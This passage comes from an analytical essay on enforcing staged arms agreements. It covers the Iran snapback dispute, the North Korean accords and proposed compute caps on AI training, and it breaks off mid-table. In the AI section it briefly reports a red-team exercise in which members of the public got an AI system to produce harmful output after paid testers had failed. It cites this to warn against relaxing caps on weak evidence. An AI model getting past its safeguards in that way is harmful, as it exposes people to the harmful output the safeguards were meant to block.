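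It is less clear whether Iran had followed paragraph 36. In its fact sheet, Iran counts four Joint Commission meetings after the American exit, two of them between foreign ministers, as use of the dispute procedure. The European governments replied that Iran had never triggered it, according to Agence Europe's *Germany, France and United Kingdom trigger dispute resolution mechanism of nuclear agreement*. The deal didn't specify when a complaint at a meeting became a formal referral. A drafter could avoid this argument by requiring a written referral and naming an official to register it.

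### Two complaints in 2020

By November 2019 Iran was enriching uranium to 4.5%, had resumed enrichment at Fordow and held more uranium than the deal allowed. In January 2020 it announced that its programme no longer faced any operational restrictions. On 14 January France, Germany and Britain (the E3) referred the matter to the Joint Commission. They said they wanted to preserve the deal and were not joining the American "maximum pressure" campaign, according to The Iran Primer's *Europeans Trigger Nuclear Deal Dispute Mechanism*.

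In *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2020), published by Iran Watch, Russia said it saw no reason for the referral and warned that the referral could make a return to the original terms impossible. Ten days later Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief and coordinator of the Joint Commission, announced that the participants needed more time. His *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants* (2020) acknowledged "differences on modalities" but extended the timeline. The extension became indefinite on 4 February, according to a chart in Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The deal allowed this. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) points out that the deal set no limit on the number or length of extensions and left good faith as the main check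 on abuse.

The United States wanted faster action because the UN arms embargo on Iran was due to end that October. On 20 August Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Security Council of Iranian non-performance and claimed to have started the 30-day countdown. JURIST's *UN Security Council rejects US request to reimpose Iran sanctions* (2020) reports the US position that Resolution 2231 itself justified the request. The resolution lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants", and no clause removes a state that leaves the deal.

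Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, all except the Dominican Republic, held that the United States had lost the right to use the snapback when it withdrew from the deal, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Indonesia, the Council's president in August 2020, said it could take no further action without a consensus. Niger took over the presidency in September and kept to that decision, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020).

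The thirteen had the better argument, because a list of names shows who the participants were in 2015, and it would be odd if a state could abandon its side of a bargain and still enforce the other side's. The International Court of Justice had made a similar point in 1971, when it said that a party could not disown its obligations and keep the rights that went with them. The United States still declared the UN sanctions restored in September 2020. Almost no other government acted on the declaration, and the next administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

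### The European notification of August 2025

The E3 waited more than five and a half years to take their own complaint to the Security Council. Iran began enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade, in 2021. It also stopped the additional inspections the deal required. Talks on restoring the deal failed in 2022.

On Transition Day in October 2023, the E3 and the EU kept the sanctions that were due to end, citing Iran's breaches. They could do this without the Security Council because paragraph 36 let a complaining party stop meeting some of its commitments. This response was milder than the snapback and closer to a freeze.

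In the summer of 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the E3 offered to postpone the snapback's expiry if Iran took three steps. UKPOL's *UK, France and Germany trigger UN 'snapback' over Iran* lists them as resuming negotiations with the United States, complying with its IAEA obligations and addressing its highly enriched uranium. The last two concerned Iran's existing obligations, but the nuclear deal did not require Iran to negotiate a new agreement with the United States, which had left the deal and had just attacked Iran.

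On 28 August the E3 notified the Council. Their letter, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), used IAEA reports to compare Iran's conduct with the deal's terms.

| Subject | Limit | What the letter cites |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg | 372.3 kg in November 2019, and 8,413.3 kg in May 2025 |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | Up to 60%, with 408.6 kg at that level |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes | 132.7 tonnes in February 2020, after which the IAEA lost track |
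| Fordow | No enrichment | Enrichment from 2019, later up to 60% |

During the 30 days, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. This was a concession, at least on paper, but the E3 didn't consider it enough to withdraw their notification.

On 19 September the Council voted on the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, nine members voted against, and two abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline by six months failed by the same margin. The six old resolutions took effect again at midnight GMT on 27 September, and the E3 (2025) welcomed their reinstatement.

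### The legal dispute

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) objected first to the procedure, arguing that the notification was contrary to the dispute mechanism because the E3 had not completed the steps in paragraph 36. The E3 answered that they had triggered the mechanism in January 2020, that the coordinator had acknowledged this, and that ministers had met in December 2020. They had then negotiated for years, and Iran had rejected two proposed settlements in 2022.

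The wording mostly favours the E3. Under Resolution 2231, a participant state only has to "believe" that another is in significant non-performance, and the resolution merely encourages participants to use the dispute steps first. But paragraph 36 of the deal puts those steps before a notification, and no document recorded the end of the indefinite extension of 2020. The E3 would have had a stronger case if they had announced the end of the extension and taken the dispute through the remaining stages, which needed only a few weeks.

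Iran and Russia also argued that the E3 had themselves broken the deal. European governments had promised to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions but had largely failed, and in 2023 they had kept their own sanctions in place. Russia called the notification unlawful in Iran Watch's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025). The E3 replied that they had consistently upheld their commitments.

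The hardest part of the dispute to settle is whether the return of American sanctions justified Iran's reductions. If it entitled Iran to stop performing, Iran was arguably not in breach when the E3 complained. But if the reductions exceeded what Iran could justify, the E3 could lawfully respond in 2023. Paragraphs 26 and 36 let each side stop performing "in whole or in part" but set no test of proportionality, and nobody had authority to decide whose non-performance came first. The E3 probably have the better case, because they had stayed in the deal and Iran kept expanding its programme while claiming to remain in the deal too. But that judgement depends on the whole history of the deal, and the Council never made it.

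The third argument, made by Russia and China according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*, is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Iran repeated this in a letter of 2 December 2026, reported in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*, and objected to any further UN reports on the subject. But under paragraph 9 of the resolution, the expiry would not occur if the old sanctions had already returned. The argument therefore works only if the E3's notification was invalid.

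### What followed

Some of the UN's most powerful members now enforce its sanctions on Iran, while others treat them as non-existent. In June 2026 France, Britain, the United States and five other states, including Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called on all governments to apply the sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026).

Russia and China resisted the attempt to reactivate the committee that had overseen the sanctions, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026). In September they vetoed an American resolution to extend the mandate of the committee's panel of experts, which tracked violations. The snapback had protected the sanctions from a veto, but extending the panel's mandate needed an ordinary vote, which could be vetoed.

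The United States then announced that it would set up a monitoring panel outside the UN. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) quotes the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, as saying that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. If he is right, Russia was acting on its view that the arms embargo no longer existed. An outside panel can publish such claims, but it has no authority over a government that rejects the sanctions.

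Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, according to the IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear facilities. In the quarter before November's board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors see.

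Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. It no longer knows where that uranium is. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This finding reflects missing evidence and doesn't establish that Iran is building a bomb.

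The two sides blame each other for the lack of access. At the November board meeting, the E3 and the United States accused Tehran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat quoted Iran's deputy foreign minister as saying that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. The IAEA has proposed small technical steps that might lead to a wider agreement.

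The snapback does not account for all of this. Iran had shut out the inspectors after the first strikes, almost three months before the sanctions returned, and the war of 2026 would have disrupted inspections anyway. But the return of sanctions used up the Europeans' main bargaining tool without restoring any limit on Iran's programme.

### Whether the threat worked

Iran kept to the main limits from January 2016 until May 2019. The threat of snapback may have helped, but Iran also hoped for trade and investment, and the two motives are impossible to separate. After 2018, American sanctions scared off most of the companies that UN sanctions would have deterred, so the E3 were threatening to take away a benefit that Iran had already largely lost.

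The size of the penalty also made it hard to use. In February 2020 Iran was 2.7 tonnes over the heavy-water limit. No European government was going to abandon the whole deal over that, or over the first step from 3.67% to 4.5% enrichment. Iran could therefore exceed the limits in small steps, as Schelling's cheat does when the only available retaliation is large.

Suppose Iran's compliance is worth 100 to the E3 and a snapback would end all of it. A breach that removes 5 isn't worth punishing, because the E3 would lose the other 95. The same is true of the next few breaches. Once Iran has taken back 90, the E3 can use a snapback with only 10 at risk, but there is little compliance left to save. This example leaves out the value of deterring the next breach, which might justify acting sooner, but it fits the E3's behaviour fairly well.

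The E3 could impose a smaller penalty by withholding part of their own relief, as they did in 2023, but Iran was getting little from Europe by then. A better design would have allowed the Council's sanctions to return in parts. For example, excess heavy water might have brought back the ban on selling Iran certain equipment, and 60% enrichment might have brought back the arms embargo and the banking restrictions.

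The deadline also distorted the timing. In August 2025 the inspectors were already gone and Iran had just been attacked, but the E3 acted then largely because the snapback would expire in October. A snapback should last at least as long as the limits it protects. If this one had lasted as long as the enrichment cap, the E3 could have given the Cairo agreement a few months to work.

An automatic penalty also depends on governments agreeing that it has started. In 2020 almost everyone rejected the trigger, so the sanctions did not return. In 2025 the Council was divided, and governments now follow two incompatible versions of the law. Sanctions can still partly work, because each country that refuses to trade with Iran does some damage. A reversion that sets a ceiling on weapons would work much less well, because A and B would each build to a different limit.

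Drafters could reduce this risk without giving the accused a veto. They could give an official or a small panel five days to check whether the accuser is still a party, has completed the earlier steps, and has filed in time. These questions are narrower than whether B hid 60 launchers, and the agreement could make the answers binding. The American claim of 2020 would have failed the first check if the text had ended a party's right to complain when it left. The E3 would have had to close the 2020 extension before filing, and Iran would have had one less reason to call the result illegal.

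## Step-for-step exchange with North Korea

Most of the exchange in the Iran deal took place on a single day in January 2016. Two earlier agreements with North Korea spread the exchange over years, trading fuel, reactors and diplomatic concessions for limits on nuclear work. Under both North Korean agreements, one side accused the other of a breach while each still owed much of what it had promised.

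### Oil, reactors and a late inspection

Spent fuel from a reactor contains plutonium, which a state can separate and use in bombs. The IAEA discovered that North Korea had diverted such fuel, and the standoff that followed ended in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea. *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea* (Kerr, 2002) describes the terms. North Korea froze its reactors and let inspectors monitor the spent fuel. The United States set up an international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build two light-water reactors, a type less useful for making bomb material. KEDO would also supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year during construction.

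North Korea received oil each year in return for the freeze. The reactors were a much bigger reward, and the negotiators attached a condition to them. According to a fact sheet by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), KEDO could not deliver significant nuclear components for the first reactor until the IAEA had resolved its questions about North Korea's past activities and North Korea fully complied with its inspection duties. North Korea had to allow special inspections if the agency asked for them.

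This gate was sensible but a long way off. The first reactor was supposed to be ready by 2003, and by late 2002 nobody expected it before 2008. Harrison (2005) points out in *Did North Korea Cheat?* that the IAEA had no right to search for undeclared facilities until workers had completed a "significant portion" of that reactor. Each side also wanted the other to go first. American officials thought the inspections could take three to four years and wanted them to start early, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. North Korea was reluctant, partly because it feared that Washington would not finish the reactors.

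Washington was also slow to keep its promise to move towards normal political and economic relations, and The Foreign Service Journal (2005) blames it for failing to end enmity and lift sanctions. North Korea threatened to break out of the accord in 1997 and soon afterwards began to acquire centrifuges from Pakistan. Centrifuges enrich uranium, which gives a state a second route to a bomb. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that North Korea was hedging against American delay. It could also have meant to cheat all along and used the delay as an excuse.

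### The uranium accusation

Arms Control Today's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program* describes how American intelligence on the centrifuges was sketchy in the late 1990s and grew firmer in 2002. In June 2002, an intelligence estimate mentioned a growing belief that North Korea had at least a research project. Evidence of much larger purchases of centrifuge parts emerged in July, and by September analysts had concluded that North Korea was moving to production.

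On 3 October the American envoy James Kelly told North Korean officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about the programme. They called the charge a fabrication. The next day a more senior official, Kang Sok Ju, met the delegation. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Discloses Secret Nuclear Arms Program* reported that American officials quoted him as saying, "We have a nuclear weapons program and more." North Korea later said that Kang had claimed only that it was "entitled to possess" nuclear weapons and more powerful ones. Kelly acknowledged that he had not confronted the North Koreans with evidence, so the public case depended heavily on the reported admission, of which there was no agreed record.

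KEDO announced on 14 November that it would stop oil deliveries starting in December and resume them only after North Korea took "concrete and credible actions to dismantle completely" its enrichment programme. That same day, the IAEA's director-general said Pyongyang had not yet answered his letter asking about the programme. Russia criticised North Korea but urged KEDO's members to keep their commitments.

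North Korea replied that the halt itself violated the Agreed Framework. It expelled the inspectors at the end of December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It also restarted its reactor and said it had separated plutonium from the stored fuel. In January 2004 it showed a sample of the metal to Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist. Hecker writes in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) that North Korea later used the separated plutonium in a nuclear test.

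North Korea would also have struggled to meet KEDO's condition for restarting the oil. Five years later, American intelligence officials still said they did not know where the uranium programme was based, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). If North Korea had handed over centrifuges, KEDO could not have told whether those were all it had.

### What the intelligence turned out to be worth

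In 2007 the intelligence official Joseph DeTrani told senators that the agencies had only "mid-confidence" that North Korea's uranium enrichment programme still existed. AFP's *US Now Uncertain About North Korean Uranium Program* (2007) explains that this level allows for alternative views or incomplete corroboration. After an outcry, Space War's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program* reported DeTrani as saying that the agencies were not revising their 2002 judgment, made with "high confidence", that North Korea had sought an enrichment capability. They were less sure that the effort had continued.

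The larger claim of 2002 held up less well. That November, the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. The CIA described the plant more vaguely in later reports and then stopped mentioning it. North Korea had imported many components, but outsiders doubted that it had a working plant.

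In November 2010, North Korea showed Hecker a hall at its Yongbyon nuclear complex with what its engineers said were 2,000 centrifuges. On all six of his earlier trips to the country, officials had denied having any enrichment activities. They now said construction had begun in April 2009. Hecker could not confirm that the plant was running, but he estimated it could produce up to 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year if its operators reconfigured it.

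This discovery makes the denials very hard to believe, and it is difficult to see how engineers could have installed 2,000 centrifuges in 19 months without years of earlier work. But it doesn't show that a production plant existed, or was close to existing, in 2002.

### Whether the breach had to end the freeze

Even Harrison, the best-known sceptic about the American charge, accepted that North Korea had technically broken the Agreed Framework. The Framework's operative clauses froze only the plutonium programme, but North Korea had also reaffirmed an agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment plants, whether for reactor fuel or for bombs. Harrison objected that Washington had treated a limited, perhaps civilian, enrichment effort as a weapons programme nearing production. Talking Points Memo noted that Robert Gallucci, who had negotiated the Framework in 1994, co-wrote a critique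 of Harrison's article. Supporters of the deal could therefore accept that North Korea had breached it.

Those who wanted a firm response had good reasons. If B freezes one route to a bomb and secretly opens another, A is making concessions for a limit that will soon restrict little. A government that overlooks one violation can also expect others. And because the programme was hidden, A could not watch it and wait for the right moment to act. Kelly said in 2006 that North Korea had owned well over a thousand centrifuges since about 1998.

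The other reading is based on what each route could produce and how soon. North Korea could separate the plutonium in its stored fuel within months, using equipment it already had. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that 1,300 high-performance centrifuges would have to run continuously for three years to make the 60 kg of uranium needed for one simple bomb. Pakistan's president later said that his country's smuggling network had supplied 12 to 20 complete centrifuges, along with designs and parts. The CIA itself forecast that the uranium plant was years from full operation.

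The freeze was real, and inspectors were verifying it. Hecker estimated that after it ended, North Korea built up 24 to 42 kg of plutonium, enough for four to eight primitive weapons. In *U.S. admits doubts on Korea arms*, Senator Jack Reed called the American decision "very costly" and blamed it for a fourfold increase in North Korea's weapons.

The second reading is stronger, mainly because Washington had a better option. It could have kept supplying oil while the freeze held, and announced that no nuclear components would arrive until North Korea had accounted for its centrifuges. The agreement already made those components conditional on full clearance. This would have put the reactors, a much larger reward than the oil, at risk without ending the verified part of the deal. Instead, KEDO stopped the oil first and left the future of the reactors for later review.

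This might not have worked. North Korea might have restarted its reactor anyway, and the centrifuge work would have gone on while the two sides argued. Congress would also have been hard to persuade to buy oil for a government that was breaking its word. But even if North Korea had kept enriching uranium in secret, it would not have had the plutonium it used for its first bombs.

The accusation also suited officials who had never liked the deal. In October 2002 the Nautilus Institute's *The Agreed Framework Is Dead, Long Live the Agreed Framework* found "no innocent explanation" for the enrichment, but also called the breach a perfect opportunity for the deal's opponents in the administration. As with the INF Treaty, a genuine breach can also give officials an occasion to leave an agreement they already disliked.

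### Action for action

The United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas tried again in the Six-Party Talks. In September 2005 North Korea pledged to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes in return for aid, security and better relations. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said at the time that later agreements on implementation would have to deal with "difficult issues of verification".

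The first of these agreements, *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2007), adopted the principle of "action for action", under which each side takes a step as the other does. The second, *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2007), followed in October.

| Phase | Deadline | What North Korea owed | What it would get | What happened |
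|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial actions | 60 days, to 14 April 2007 | Shut and seal Yongbyon, and readmit inspectors | 50,000 tons of fuel oil, and the start of its removal from the US terrorism list | Both sides delivered in July 2007 |
| Second phase | 31 December 2007 | Disable three plants, and declare all its nuclear programmes | Fuel oil or other aid, up to a total of a million tons, and removal from the list "in parallel" | Declaration in June 2008, removal in October 2008, disablement never finished |
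| Final phase | None set | Abandon everything | Left for later talks | Never began |

The first phase ran three months late because of a dispute over North Korean money frozen in a Macau bank. In September 2005 the US Treasury had accused the bank, Banco Delta Asia, of laundering money for North Korea, and the Macau authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. Washington regarded this as law enforcement, but Pyongyang regarded it as an attack and stayed away from the talks for more than a year. American negotiators promised in February 2007 to resolve the matter within 30 days, but the six governments did not put that promise in the agreement. Other banks then refused to handle the money, and North Korea would not shut its reactor until it received the money in June.

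Nobody declared a breach, and this patience was justified because everyone could see what was delaying the shutdown, and Washington could remove the obstacle. Arms Control Today's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* reports that the IAEA found good cooperation once its inspectors returned.

### The verification step nobody wrote down

In the second phase, North Korea had to supply a "complete and correct" declaration. The October agreement did not specify who would check whether it was correct, how, or when, and it did not make removal from the terrorism list depend on a check. The U.S. State Department said removal would depend on North Korea providing the declaration and disabling its facilities.

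North Korea submitted its nuclear declaration on 26 June 2008, almost six months late. That day, President George W. Bush notified Congress that he intended to remove the country from the list of state sponsors of terrorism, which started a 45-day waiting period. Rice (2008), in *US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice on the North Korea Declaration*, acknowledged that the verification protocol was still "to be worked out". Earlier that month, she had said Washington would use the 45 days to judge North Korea's cooperation on verification. She wanted access to sites, samples and records, as well as interviews with staff.

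The 45 days ended on 11 August without a verification protocol, and North Korea stayed on the list. It stopped disabling its nuclear plants on 14 August. In *North Korea statement on suspending activities to disable nuclear facilities* (2008), issued by the state news agency KCNA, the foreign ministry argued that no agreement made verification a condition of removal from the list. The ministry said verification belonged to the final phase, when inspectors should also confirm that South Korea held no American nuclear weapons. It called the suspension a countermeasure under the principle of "action for action".

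The American negotiator, Christopher Hill, answered that a declaration without a protocol was "only half the obligation", as Arms Control Today's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* reported. He told reporters, including The Washington Times (2008), that he was asking only for rules on future verification and did not yet need to verify the declaration. The six governments had agreed in July to set up a verification mechanism, but had not made removal from the list conditional on it.

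North Korea had the better reading of the October agreement. A declaration that nobody can check isn't worth much, but that was a reason to demand a protocol in October 2007, before promising anything in exchange. Washington had a sounder objection that it hardly used. The disablement was also due by December 2007, and in August 2008 it was still unfinished. (The other parties were behind with their fuel as well.)

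No court or council could settle the dispute. The American Society of International Law's *Six-Party Talks Produce Action Plan on North Korean Nuclear Disarmament* describes the February agreement as political commitments rather than a treaty, so the law of material breach did not apply. Each government withheld its own step and called the other's conduct a violation.

North Korea then barred monitors from the main facilities at Yongbyon and began restoring its plutonium plant. On 11 October the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, relying on verification terms that were partly oral. When the six governments met in December to write the terms down, North Korea refused to include sampling, and the meeting failed. North Korea left the talks in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch.

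A clear sentence on verification in the October 2007 agreement would have prevented this quarrel, but North Korea might have refused to sign it. The vague version still achieved something, since Hecker found in November 2010 that the reactor had not run since July 2007. Negotiators who can't agree on how to verify a step can leave the question open, but they should state which benefits will be withheld until they settle it.

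### Which disputes should stop which steps

The February 2007 agreement set up five working groups, on subjects ranging from denuclearisation to relations between Japan and North Korea. In principle, progress in one group was not to affect the others. But the parties also agreed to implement all five groups' plans "as a whole in a coordinated manner", which encourages a government to hold back one plan until it is satisfied with another. Japan withheld its share of the energy aid because of a dispute over North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens. This did less harm than the frozen bank accounts, because the other parties could continue without Japan's fuel, but only Washington could resolve the problem with the accounts.

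Uranium and plutonium are harder to treat separately because, like missiles and bombers, they can substitute for each other. A serious breach claim about one should therefore affect the other, but only by delaying the next reward, not by stopping the payments that sustain an existing limit. In the case of A and B, A should keep paying its share of the inspectors' costs even while it holds back its third cut.

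Inspectors' access needs the most protection from "action for action". In 2008 North Korea closed Yongbyon to monitors and got what it wanted within weeks. If access is just another concession to trade, a party will withdraw it in a dispute, when the others need it most. An agreement can make withdrawal less tempting by providing a small, regular benefit in return for access, which the other side may withhold only if access is denied.

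Inspectors at Yongbyon could not have found centrifuges hidden elsewhere, and they found none before 2002. But the centrifuge plant Hecker saw in 2010 was in a Yongbyon building he had visited in February 2008 to check the disablement work. North Korea said it had started building the plant in April 2009, the month it expelled the inspectors.

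## What a staged limit on AI training would restrict and how it could be checked

Most proposals for limiting AI by agreement restrict training, the process that creates a model by adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers. They measure it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on training compute for any one model.

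### Why the limits count operations

Governments worry about what a model can do, not how much arithmetic went into it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. A developer can estimate the compute in advance:

training compute ≈ number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues measures computing capacity in units of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. On their assumptions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours.

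Chips are also easier to track than ideas or software. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make the parts. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

### What a cap misses

A fixed compute cap gets looser over time because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed falls to a third each year. If that trend continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve as much as one 27 times larger today. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues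 cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2.

A freeze on training compute is weaker than a freeze on launchers. If A and B both cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, each can still train a better model a year later without breaking the limit.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict the design of faster chips and research that makes training more efficient. To check this, they propose interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of their plan to verify, since a few people can work out a better algorithm without a large data centre.

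A cap on training also misses some later improvements to a model. Developers can train a finished model further, which is called post-training, or let it use more computation per answer during inference, the running of a trained model. The draft caps post-training of older models at 10²³ FLOP but sets no similar cap on inference, because capping inference would need more invasive controls. A cap on new training would not prevent someone from using an existing model that becomes dangerous with enough inference.

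Finally, a party can divide its work into many small runs. A hundred experiments of 10²² FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and they may reveal a better algorithm. A party might also train one large model across several linked data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Drafters should at least apply the limit to the total compute used to train a single model, wherever and whenever the training takes place.

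### Caps that fall and caps that rise

The launcher schedule only gets tighter. A schedule for AI could also tighten, with the cap falling from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ and then to 10²⁴ as the parties gain confidence in the checks. Or the cap could start low and rise as safety research advances. The table shows what would happen if A accused B of a breach while the cap stood at 10²⁵.

| Response | Falling schedule | Rising schedule |
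|---|---|---|
| Schedule continues | Cap drops to 10²⁴ | Cap rises to 10²⁶ |
| Freeze | Cap stays at 10²⁵ | Cap stays at 10²⁵ |
| Release | No cap for A | No cap for A |
| Reversion | Cap returns to 10²⁶ | Cap returns to 10²⁴ |

On a rising schedule, a freeze keeps the limit tight, so a false accusation delays the benefits of larger models but doesn't let A train one. A release is far more dangerous because it removes the limit altogether. A might falsely accuse B on a falling schedule to avoid a tighter limit, or on a rising schedule to stop B from training a model that would overtake A's.

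If a cap rises in stages, reverting to an earlier stage restores a stricter cap but can't undo training already done. If B trained a model at 10²⁵ while that was lawful, B still has the model after the cap returns to 10²⁴, and may have many copies.

### When a cap should rise

Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. The difference can be small in practice, because a cap raised high enough no longer restricts anyone.

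He judges conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means that the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it. Verifiability means that all parties can tell whether it has been met. Preservation of sovereignty means that states keep a plausible way out if they change their minds. Precedent means that a similar condition has worked in earlier agreements. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These are some of his ratings:

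| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The last condition comes closest to what matters, but someone has to define "far enough". Finke describes a test in which paid testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had been enough to raise a cap, the parties would have raised it based on a safeguard that was about to fail.

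The absence of incidents is easier to check but easier to manipulate, since a party that wanted to keep the cap low could cause an incident. A good record with small models is also weak evidence about larger ones.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap on training. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties hadn't accepted any conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the agreement for two more years or end it. This seems to mean that the cap would lapse if they agreed on nothing, so a party that wanted to train without limits could reject every proposal and wait. It would be safer to keep the cap until the parties agree on a replacement, though states might then hesitate to join.

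He would also let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to train at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to respond before the new one was ready. The clause protects them less against one of their own members, because a party that already has 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within hours of leaving and reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days.

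### The most detailed draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, aims to prevent superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. It sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
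| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from supervised exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The upper limit is strict. It is lower than the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the lower number to allow for better algorithms.

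Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Someone with exactly 16 would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, in four years the same chips could match what a run of that size achieves today in about nine days.

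The draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If a new algorithm made the old cap unsafe and the head lowered it, either government could therefore restore the old cap by vetoing the change. The draft could instead keep an emergency reduction in force until both governments voted to lift it.

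Scher and colleagues also sketch six stages that could lead to the full agreement and beyond it. They call this a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and share limited information.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and announce major training runs in advance.
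3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They apply the solutions and allow it to be built.

The outline has no deadlines for these stages and no test for moving from one to the next. That may be reasonable for the first two, which restrict very little. But a state considering whether to accept the fourth stage would want to know who decides when the sixth can begin.

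### Checking declared data centres

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Some of the tools for checking declared sites are much closer to ready than others.

| Tool | What it can check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Usable now, if states grant access |
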